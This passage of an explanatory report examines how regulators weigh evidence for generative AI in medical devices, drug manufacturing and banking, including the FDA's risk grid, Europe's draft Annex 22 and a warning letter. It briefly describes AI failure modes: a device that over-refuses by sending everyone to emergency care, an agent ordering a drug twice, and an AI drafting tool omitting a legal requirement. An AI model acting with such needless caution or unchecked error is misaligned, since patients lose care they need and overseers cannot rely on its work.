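Comparing a new device with an earlier one works well for a program that measures tumours on scans, because the manufacturer can run the old and new programs on the same 300 scans and compare the measurements. The method works badly for a chatbot that discusses the scan with the patient, because there is probably no earlier device with that use. The chatbot could also invent a finding or start giving treatment advice, which the measuring program could not do.

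### The one apparent precedent

The Congressional Research Service found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Then, in late June 2026, a small company, UpDoc, announced that its diabetes app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". According to the law firm Steptoe, the FDA had quietly cleared the app in December 2025.

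The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the plan, including the starting and maximum doses and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and a fixed algorithm calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. The language model handles the conversation.

This design made the 510(k) route possible. UpDoc compared its app with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. The FDA's clearance letter and summary (2025) list software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and state that "no clinical testing was performed". Stanford researchers had run a randomised trial of voice-based insulin management. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies that trial as the app's clinical origin, but the FDA's published summaries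 do not rely on it.

The conversation still carries risk even if a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the dose will be wrong even though the algorithm works as designed. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, says the main question about the language model is whether it extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place.

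The public record doesn't show what would satisfy a medical-device regulator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model and reports no error rate for the conversation. It does set strict criteria for future changes to the app. UpDoc may make certain changes without a new application if the updated software passes 100% of its automated tests, converts units without error and keeps the dosing logic deterministic. Data from a new source, such as a different glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly. Perfection is much easier to require in these tests because each has one right answer.

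The FDA has apparently cleared one device that contains a language model, but none in which a generative model is known to make the medical decision. MedTech Dive could therefore still write in September 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", though that seems too strong if UpDoc's description of its own app is right.

In March 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI, which brings closer contact with the agency but no permission to sell. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes the government as letting medical AI reach patients first, with its safety to be proved later. If that is accurate, patients may already be using generative devices that the FDA has not authorised.

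### The two-axis risk grid

The discussion paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It gives information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
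- It takes an action on its own.

The other axis is how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to hospital and advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin are both high, even though they are only information. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

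Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices, which considers how likely harm is and how severe. The expected harm from one use is roughly

chance of a wrong output × chance that nobody catches it × harm if nobody does

The grid covers the last two terms. Testing has to establish the first, which must be lower for devices higher on the grid. If a doctor catches nine wrong doses in ten, a supervised system can make ten times as many errors as an autonomous one and cause the same expected harm.

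The FDA would judge a function by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction to take more insulin wouldn't turn it into neutral information. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. Even a measurement that doesn't tell anyone what to do can be dangerous if the reader has no way to check it.

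A conversation can also move across the grid. A patient might start by asking what basal insulin is and, ten messages later, ask how many units to take tonight. The FDA would therefore consider realistic whole conversations, which are much more expensive to test than single questions.

The grid's main weakness is that it doesn't specify what evidence is required at each position. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't describe the scrutiny it would apply in each region or how the regions relate to the existing device Classes I, II and III (low, moderate and high risk). Two manufacturers could agree that their products belong in the same place on the grid but disagree about whether either needs a clinical trial.

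### Examining a device like a clinician

Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the FDA writes that the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical schools have the same problem because they cannot test a student on every possible patient. They test a range of skills, then supervise the new doctor's practice.

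The FDA is considering something similar. A manufacturer would first run benchmarks, which are standard, reusable tests that need no live patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What testers would check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's purpose; admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient who describes a heart attack |
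| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Reading a weight in pounds as kilograms and more than doubling a dose |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewordings; performance across groups of patients | Giving worse advice to people who write in dialect |
| Agents only | Safe planning; noticing tool errors; stopping for human approval before irreversible steps | Ordering a drug twice because the first order timed out |

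Excessive caution would count as a failure too. A device that sends everyone to the emergency department misses no heart attacks, but it wastes patients' time and fills hospitals. China's cap on refusals is based on the same reasoning.

The manufacturer would test the finished device with its instructions, retrieval system, filters and user interface. A foundation model's score on a medical exam would therefore prove little about a product built on it. This seems right, because a model that answers dosing questions correctly can still get a patient's dose wrong if the product gives it last year's blood test.

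The comparison with doctors is useful but has limits. A doctor who can explain why two drugs are dangerous together will probably notice when a patient is taking both. A model might explain the danger correctly in an exam but miss it when the patient mentioned one of the drugs by brand name 40 messages earlier. The generalisability tests, which have no real equivalent in medical exams, may therefore be the most informative of the ten.

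Lenz is less impressed by the new vocabulary and argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. Her more serious objection is about acceptance criteria. Manufacturers are supposed to set these in advance, based on what they designed the device to do, but the paper doesn't discuss how to derive them for a device whose outputs vary. For example, a manufacturer couldn't use the ten elements to decide whether missing one emergency in 200 is acceptable.

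Public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients, so the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep secret datasets and run some of the testing. The idea is promising, and shared tests would also make scores comparable, unlike the question banks that providers in China write themselves.

Under the FDA's suggested principles, the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The same would apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", so a manufacturer presumably couldn't use one of a developer's models to grade another. Innolitics, which has promoted AI graders since 2024, interprets this as conditional permission to use them, but a discussion paper can't give permission. A manufacturer would also still have to measure how often the grader is wrong.

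### Confirming it with patients and clinicians

Benchmarks can't show what happens when a tired nurse reads the output at 3 a.m. The FDA therefore suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five approaches in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

| Approach | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | How people would have reacted to its output |
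| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but staff don't see its output | Whether staff would follow a wrong answer |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Symptoms and behaviour that the script leaves out |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing who produced it | Mistakes that clinicians also tend to make |
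| Prospective study | People use the device in care and researchers follow the results | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The FDA writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". This may matter more to manufacturers than anything else it says about testing, since such a study can cost more than building the software.

Someone also has to decide how well a device must perform. Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether to compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get. A night-time advice app may look poor if patients would otherwise see a consultant, but very good if they would otherwise wait until Monday.

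The choice of comparator affects how many cases a manufacturer needs. Suppose clinicians get 5% of insulin adjustments wrong and the device is exactly as good. The manufacturer wants an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% confidence interval, that the device is less than two percentage points worse. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate and d is the margin. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, it gives about 1,900 cases for the device and another 1,900 for the clinicians. If the FDA wanted a margin of one point, each group would need about 7,500. Having both judge the same cases can reduce these numbers, but the choice of margin still matters far more than most of the testing details, and the FDA hasn't suggested one. It asks commenters how to set endpoints and sample sizes.

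A model and a clinician can also make errors equally often but cause different amounts of harm. The clinician's typical mistake might be two units of insulin too few, while the model's might be a misplaced decimal point. A useful study would count dangerous errors separately, even though this makes the samples smaller.

### A note summariser and a dose adjuster

Consider two products. The first condenses a patient's records into one page for a doctor to read before an appointment. The second talks to patients with diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take, with a generative model choosing the dose. No position on the grid comes with an official list of evidence, but a plausible set for each product would look like this:

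| | Note summariser | Dose adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Gives a doctor non-directive information | Directs a patient's action |
| Consequences of an error | Usually limited, but severe if it drops an allergy | Severe |
| Main benchmarks | Missing and invented facts; long or contradictory records; repeated runs | Dose calculations; signs of dangerously low blood sugar; missing readings; reworded questions; different groups of patients |
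| Clinical confirmation | Past records, then clinicians' review of the summaries | Actors and shadow deployment, then a prospective study |
| Monitoring | Regular checks of sampled summaries against the records | Frequent clinician review, prompt investigation of low blood sugar, a new benchmark run after every model change |

For the summariser, the tester should deliberately collect records in which an omission would be dangerous. If 300 records contain a serious allergy and every summary mentions it, the rule of three supports a claim that the summariser drops at most 1% of such allergies. If one record in ten contains a serious allergy, the tester would need about 3,000 randomly chosen records to find 300. Even 1% may be too high, because a doctor reading a tidy summary has little reason to look for a missing allergy.

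The summariser may not be a medical device. Innolitics notes that some documentation agents may fall outside the FDA's remit, and US law excludes some software that supports professionals' decisions. The FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules on low-risk devices. In any of these cases, the FDA might require no evidence before sale, even though the summariser would still omit the allergy.

The dose adjuster would need much more evidence than UpDoc. With UpDoc, a doctor chooses the rules and a fixed algorithm applies them, so most of the dosing is ordinary software that engineers can check line by line. The dose adjuster's generative model chooses the dose itself, and it might give the same patient a different answer on a second try. A manufacturer would be unlikely to get clearance without clinical testing.

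The dose adjuster could also move along the grid without any change in the model. If it prepared a prescription for a doctor to approve, it would be acting under supervision. If it changed the setting on an insulin pump by itself, it would be fully autonomous, and the manufacturer would also have to prove that the adjuster stops when the pump returns an error.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

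The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Wilson Sonsini describes three monitoring methods: rerunning the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model update, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in the patients, data or model. The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, and how to test them.

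Innolitics thinks this is the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the product in one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to the companies that would save money, but its point about the narrowness of premarket studies is a good one. Such a study would miss a failure like that of the advisory chatbot, whose error rate doubled after its documents changed.

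The argument is weaker for rare and severe errors. If the dose adjuster gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 5,000, a premarket test of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of finding none, so premarket evidence is indeed poor at detecting such errors. But if the product then handles 2,000 conversations a day and clinicians review 50 of them at random, they will find one dangerous answer every 100 days on average, and about 40 patients will receive one in that time.

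Reviewing suspicious conversations first would speed this up, as would linking the app to patients' glucose readings. Even so, monitoring detects harm only after some has occurred. That may be acceptable for the note summariser, whose errors a doctor can sometimes correct. For the dose adjuster, it would make more sense to start with a small number of closely watched patients and expand as evidence accumulates.

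Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. An earlier guidance document already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. Unless it can require companies to monitor their products and can withdraw a product quickly, it would be giving up evidence before sale with no guarantee of getting it later.

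### Foundation models and agents

Many device manufacturers will build on a model that another company owns and, like the Irish lender, will need evidence that only the owner has. European law relies on a contract between the two companies, but the FDA suggests letting the owner give the information directly to the regulator.

The model's owner could voluntarily submit a confidential "master file". According to Innolitics, the FDA would like it to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to give notice of updates. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file with the owner's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

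A master file is a sensible way to share secrets with a regulator, but it works only if the model's owner wants to take part. The FDA recognises that owners may have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that earns most of its model's revenue from coding may see little reason to document the model's medical failures for the FDA. It would have more reason if device manufacturers started to prefer models with a master file.

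Updates are harder because a model's owner can make them without asking the manufacturer. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to such changes. Manufacturers could pay for a fixed version, or rerun a small set of tests every night and investigate any unexpected shift. The nightly tests would catch large changes, but detecting a rise from one dangerous answer in 5,000 to one in 2,500 would take far more questions.

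The FDA proposes no separate system for agents. Covington reports that the agency treats some agents as possible devices and others as outside device law, depending on what they do, and that it asks whether agents need extra tests and oversight. The agents-only benchmark covers planning, tool errors and human checkpoints. An agent that books appointments and one that adjusts ventilators might both pass it, so the evidence for each would differ mainly because of its position on the risk grid.

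### What advisers and commenters wanted

The paper grew out of two public meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. In a summary prepared for the first, in November 2024, the FDA favoured overseeing generative devices from design through use. The committee discussed how to evaluate performance but didn't agree on who should be accountable. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that some members thought manufacturers should be accountable, while others thought the health systems that use the devices should be. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance was probably more important than national governance, because values are often local.

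Groups outside the committee disagreed too. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device manufacturers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

The second meeting, in November 2025, was about digital mental health devices. Mondaq lists clinical evidence among the meeting's four subjects and reports that experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products people can buy directly from those a clinician prescribes and oversees. They also asked for a clearer line between medical devices and general wellness products. The grid partly meets the first request, since it can place patient-facing functions higher. It doesn't address the second, and the discussion paper doesn't explain which generative products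 are devices, so a company selling a chatbot for loneliness still doesn't know whether it needs to give the FDA any evidence.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes, calling them "a meaningful conceptual advance", but wants the FDA to refine them, use them to set expectations for evidence, and keep software that isn't legally a device out of the system. The Chamber warns that a framework badly calibrated in either direction could delay useful products.

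Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who must prove that a device is safe and works. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The groups are right about testing before sale, since a small clinic can't benchmark a language model. But after sale, the hospital holds the patient records, knows how its staff use the device and sees the injuries. A developer can't monitor much without the hospital's help, so making developers solely responsible would leave unclear who has to supply the data.

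The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, whose interests conflict on this question. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, has called for oversight based on risk. Almost everyone in the debate supports that in principle, but they disagree about where the risk is high enough to justify an expensive study and who should pay for it.

The comparison with doctors also faces a legal objection. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA authorises products. If a device diagnoses, prescribes and follows up, a competency test for it begins to look like a medical licence, which a state board might reasonably think is its job to grant.

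Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has run trials with real products through its AI Airlock, which began in 2024. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where manufacturers and officials work together on how to test products that the existing rules handle badly. The first group included Philips software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. These products raise more specific questions about evidence than the FDA's 26. One is how to check that a drafted conclusion matches the report's findings. A manufacturer that completes the trial must still meet the ordinary legal requirements before selling its product.

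## What do inspectors accept in medicines manufacturing?

A drug factory must validate a process before it sells anything the process makes. Validation is documented evidence that the process gives the right result every time it is run as planned. Generative AI does not meet this requirement well. European regulators proposed in 2025 to keep it out of all critical work, but they are now reconsidering. American inspectors have objected to a company that used AI to write its quality documents and didn't check them.

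### Why variable output is a problem

A tablet maker can't measure the dose in every tablet, because testing destroys it. The company tests a few dozen from a batch of a million and infers that the rest are the same, which is reasonable only if the process treats them all alike. Before selling the product, it therefore validates the process by setting limits for the results, making several full-scale batches and recording whether they stay within the limits. If it later changes the equipment or recipe, it must decide in writing whether to repeat the validation. Validation is part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules that inspectors enforce by visiting factories and reading their records.

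The same reasoning covers software. A program that rejects underfilled vials applies the same rule on day 400 as on day 1, so an old test is still good evidence if nobody has changed the program. But a generative model might approve a batch record once and reject the same record the next time.

A process that varies randomly can still be validated. A filling machine doesn't put exactly 10 ml into every vial, but its errors cluster around the target and large ones are much rarer than small ones, so engineers can measure the spread and predict how often a vial will fall outside the limits. A language model's errors don't follow this kind of pattern. It can summarise 500 reports correctly and invent a laboratory result in the next one. The 500 good summaries suggest a failure rate below about 0.6%, but they don't show how bad a failure would be.

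### Europe's draft Annex 22

Inspectors judge factories by the EU's GMP Guide, which interprets binding law. Its annex on computer systems, Annex 11, was "never written with machine learning in mind", according to European Pharmaceutical Review. In July 2025 regulators published a draft of a new annex for AI, *Annex 22*, written with the help of PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates.

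The draft covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, a company may use them if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is fit for its purpose.

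For the models it does accept, the draft's demands on testing are stricter than most of what the AI Act asks for.

| Subject | What the draft asks for | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | An expert in the process defines them, and the company approves them before testing | Choosing a pass mark after seeing the score |
| Test data | Common and rare cases from every subgroup, enough for "adequate statistical confidence" | A good average that hides a weakness |
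| Correct answers | Verification, for example by several experts or a laboratory | A wrong answer key |
| Independence | Developers never have access to the test data, and a log records each use | A model that has learned the test |
| Exclusions | A full justification for any data left out | Dropping awkward cases |
| Explanation | A record of the features behind each decision | Right answers for irrelevant reasons |
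| Confidence | Considering an "undecided" result when confidence is very low | Forced guesses |

China's standard doesn't limit how many samples a provider may try before it reports one. Under the draft, the log of each use would at least let an inspector see if a company had run the test five times.

The draft requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but sets no numerical pass mark. The company must therefore measure its existing process first. If its staff catch 95% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 95% too. A test that allows no misses would need 59 cracked vials to show this with 95% confidence. A model that actually catches 98% would pass that test only about 30% of the time, so a company would do better to use many more cracked vials and allow a few misses. It would also need enough examples of each type of crack.

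A company can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual work. For critical processes, this may mean checking every output.

Determinism seems a poor criterion for deciding which models to allow. A company could run a language model on its own servers with the randomness switched off and get the same answer each time, but the draft would still exclude it by name. The model could also be wrong in the same way every time, or change its answer because of one extra comma. Repeatability helps investigators reproduce a failure but doesn't make failures rare. The better argument for the ban is that an inspector can check in minutes whether a language model is making critical decisions, while judging whether a company has tested it well enough could take weeks and require skills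 that few inspectors have.

### The ban may not survive

The draft has no legal force, and regulators may still change its position on generative AI. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the consultation closed in October 2025 and that European inspectors aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide updated on 19 October, still treats the July 2025 text as current, and no final version appears to have followed.

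Many respondents argued that the annex shouldn't prohibit particular technologies outright. According to GMP Publishing, which follows the rules for manufacturers, they wanted regulators to judge a system by its intended use and how critical that use is. Industry groups made the same request at a meeting with regulators in February 2026. They wanted generative AI allowed even in critical applications, given "a robust risk-based framework", according to notes published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026).

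The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a two-day expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. It wanted evidence on possible safeguards, including guardrails, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from the drug industry's European association for the first topic, regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models.

Lifting the ban might change less than the industry hopes, because language models also fit the draft's testing rules badly, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. Nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training data, so a company can't easily prove that its test data is independent. Models also explain their answers after producing them, and their probabilities don't measure how likely a statement is to be true.

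The first of these problems looks solvable, because the draft lets a company collect test data after training. The other two are harder. A company could ask the model the same question 20 times and treat disagreement among the answers as low confidence, but a model that is consistently wrong would pass that check.

### The Purolea warning letter

The line between critical and non-critical work is also not always clear. Even drafting a document can be critical, because an error in one that sets the permitted strength of a drug can affect every batch.

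The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, concerns a company that used AI for this kind of drafting. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. It told inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. (The letter calls them agents, but it describes them only drafting and advising.)

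The inspectors found that nobody had properly reviewed these documents and that the company had sold its drugs without validating the process. The owner replied that she hadn't known validation was legally required, because the AI agent never told her.

Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI.

| What the inspectors found | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| Insects, filth and leaves in the building | None |
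| A loading door that exposed production to the outdoors | None |
| Products released without tests for harmful microbes | None reported |
| Ingredients used without adequate tests, on the strength of suppliers' certificates | None reported |
| No review of batch records before release | None reported |
| Shingles and herpes products sold without FDA approval | None reported |
| No review of documents that AI had drafted | Direct |
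| No process validation | The owner had relied on the agent's advice |

Purolea's AI-related violation was failing to review the documents the AI wrote, under a rule that makes a factory's quality unit responsible for its procedures and specifications. The company would have broken the same rule if a consultant had written the documents and nobody had checked them. The warning letter doesn't identify an error in any of the AI's documents. The other findings would have led to a warning letter even if the company had used no AI.

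Reviewing the AI's documents might not have revealed the missing validation, because a reviewer could confirm that every sentence was accurate and still not notice that a requirement was absent. Finding an omission takes a reviewer who already knows the regulations and checks whether the documents cover each requirement.

Purolea had stopped production by the time the FDA sent the letter. The FDA told it to explain how it would verify the drugs still on the market, and to notify the agency before restarting. If Purolea restarts and uses AI for GMP work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also advised hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The letter doesn't specify what record would prove an adequate review, so one inspector might accept a signature while another might ask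 what the reviewer compared the document with.

Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as probably the first enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency. It was the fourth warning letter to mention AI at all, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) thought the letter didn't mean that the agency opposes AI. That fits the letter, which allows the company to use AI again if someone checks the work.

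### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives a more general method for deciding how much evidence an AI model needs. The method applies when a model produces information that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or office tasks that don't affect patients, drug quality or study results.

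In the guidance, credibility means trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for one particular use, so a model could be credible for one use but not another.

The FDA's main example is a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The FDA's example stops after step 3, so the figures in the later steps are invented.

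| Step | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the question | Which participants don't need to stay in hospital? |
| 2 | Define the model's role | The model alone decides, from baseline characteristics and laboratory values |
| 3 | Assess the risk | High |
| 4 | Plan how to establish credibility | Test on past participants whose data played no part in development, with a limit of 1% on reactions among those rated low-risk |
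| 5 | Carry out the plan | None of 300 people rated low-risk had the reaction |
| 6 | Report the results and any departures from the plan | The company left out 12 people with missing laboratory values |
| 7 | Decide whether the model is adequate for this use | The evidence supports a rate of at most about 1% |

The risk in step 3 combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high here because nothing else informs the decision and a participant could have the reaction at home. Riskier uses should have stricter acceptance criteria, and the FDA may request more detail about them.

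The draft has no table that converts risk into a number of tests, but the rule of three gives that number once someone has chosen a tolerable error rate. If the reaction were a mild headache, a limit of 10% might be acceptable, and it would be supported if about 30 people were rated low-risk and none had a reaction. For a reaction that can kill, even 1% is probably too high. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 such people, more than many trials enrol.

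If a company can't get that much evidence, step 7 lets it add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach or give up this use of the model. In the example, it could add a blood test, or keep low-risk participants in hospital for the hours when the reaction is most likely.

In the FDA's factory example, a camera system with an AI model inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to a dosing error, so the consequences are serious. Because staff also measure a sample from each batch, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

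This seems too generous for rare errors. Staff who measure 20 vials will immediately notice if a pump has drifted and is underfilling every vial, but if only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, they have a 2% chance of finding one. The camera is then almost the only protection, and the company should test it accordingly.

Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance calls for confidence intervals with all performance estimates. Where a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. If the model is used in a factory, the company should also plan how to monitor it and when to retest it. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency before testing, so in practice they would partly negotiate how much evidence to provide.

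None of this is binding, and the draft may not be finalised for some time. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the agency's AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre also plans a supplement on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing.

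Unlike Annex 22, the FDA's draft doesn't exclude generative AI. But in it the FDA asks companies that use a pre-trained model to specify the dataset used to develop it, and a drug maker that rents a foundation model usually can't do that, just as the Irish lender couldn't. The amount of information the FDA requests depends on the risk of the use, and may range from very little to everything on its list.

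## What do financial supervisors ask to see?

American bank examiners reportedly now ask about AI in every examination, but no federal text specifies how much evidence about a generative system is enough. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced their detailed, 15-year-old guidance on testing models with a version that leaves out generative AI. British regulators rely on duties that already cover everything a financial firm does, so they are likely to care more about how customers fared than about how the firm validated its model.

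### What the 2011 guidance expected

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. According to SR 11-7, a model could harm a bank if it was wrong or if staff used it for something it didn't suit. The main safeguard was "effective challenge", in which people who understood the model but had no stake in it would look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed.

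Validation had three parts, which fit a model that predicts loan defaults much better than they fit a chatbot.

| Part of validation | For a model of loan defaults | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: are the design, data and assumptions sensible? | The validator studies the equations and the data behind them | Another company usually owns the model and keeps its training data secret |
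| Ongoing monitoring: does the model still work? | The bank compares this year's borrowers with those in the original data | The supplier may change the model without notice |
| Outcomes analysis: did the predictions come true? | The bank counts the defaults | There is often no prediction to check |

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, the standard error would be 14, so the gap would be more than four standard errors and the validator would challenge the model. A real validator would allow a wider margin, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. A bank checking a chatbot's explanation of an overdraft fee has no later outcome to compare it with, so someone has to write the correct answers.

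The agencies also expected an inventory of models, a review of each at least once a year, and documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked and where it failed. They expected internal auditors to check that the validators were doing their job. Banks had to validate models they bought too, and ask the seller for its test results, but the guidance did not specify what results any model needed to pass.

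### The replacement leaves generative AI out

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, announced the replacement guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance still covers development, testing, validation, monitoring, governance and purchased models. But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving".

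Many generative systems might have fallen outside it anyway. The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates" using statistical, economic or financial theories. A chatbot's written answer about a fee would be hard to call a quantitative estimate. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any such theory behind it, so a simple program that moves money is not a model either, regardless of the amount.

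Even for the models it covers, the new guidance is a weak source of evidence requirements. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new American banking guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes generative AI. Banks can still use the technology, but the agencies have not described how to validate it. Europe's draft rules for drug factories also exclude generative AI, but that exclusion would bar its use for critical work. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. Roval AI concludes that banks are expected to write their own procedures. The company has a commercial interest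 in that conclusion because it sells software, but the conclusion does follow from the footnote.

The agencies had a reasonable case for the exclusion. Outcomes analysis and conceptual review are poorly suited to language models, and detailed guidance written in April might have been out of date by the end of the year. But the exclusion leaves an odd gap, because the federal guidance covers how a bank should validate a regression that predicts late payments but not how it should validate an agent that can close an account.

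The agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request between 24 April and 2 June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published one since.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly fills the gap. It is a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "Super Intelligence" (SI), the term US federal bodies have used for AI since an executive order that autumn. The term does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC notes that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is mainly for generative or agentic models.

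The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars. Two components appear under two pillars each. The last column of the table gives an example using the agent from earlier that refunds bank fees.

| Pillar | Components | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A document that limits the agent to refunding fees |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An estimate of what a wrong refund costs and whether the bank can reverse it |
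| Control | Human controls, either in the loop (approving each action) or on the loop (monitoring and stepping in); model risk; data governance; privacy; compliance with the law; cybersecurity | Proof that the payment system blocks unapproved refunds over $50 |
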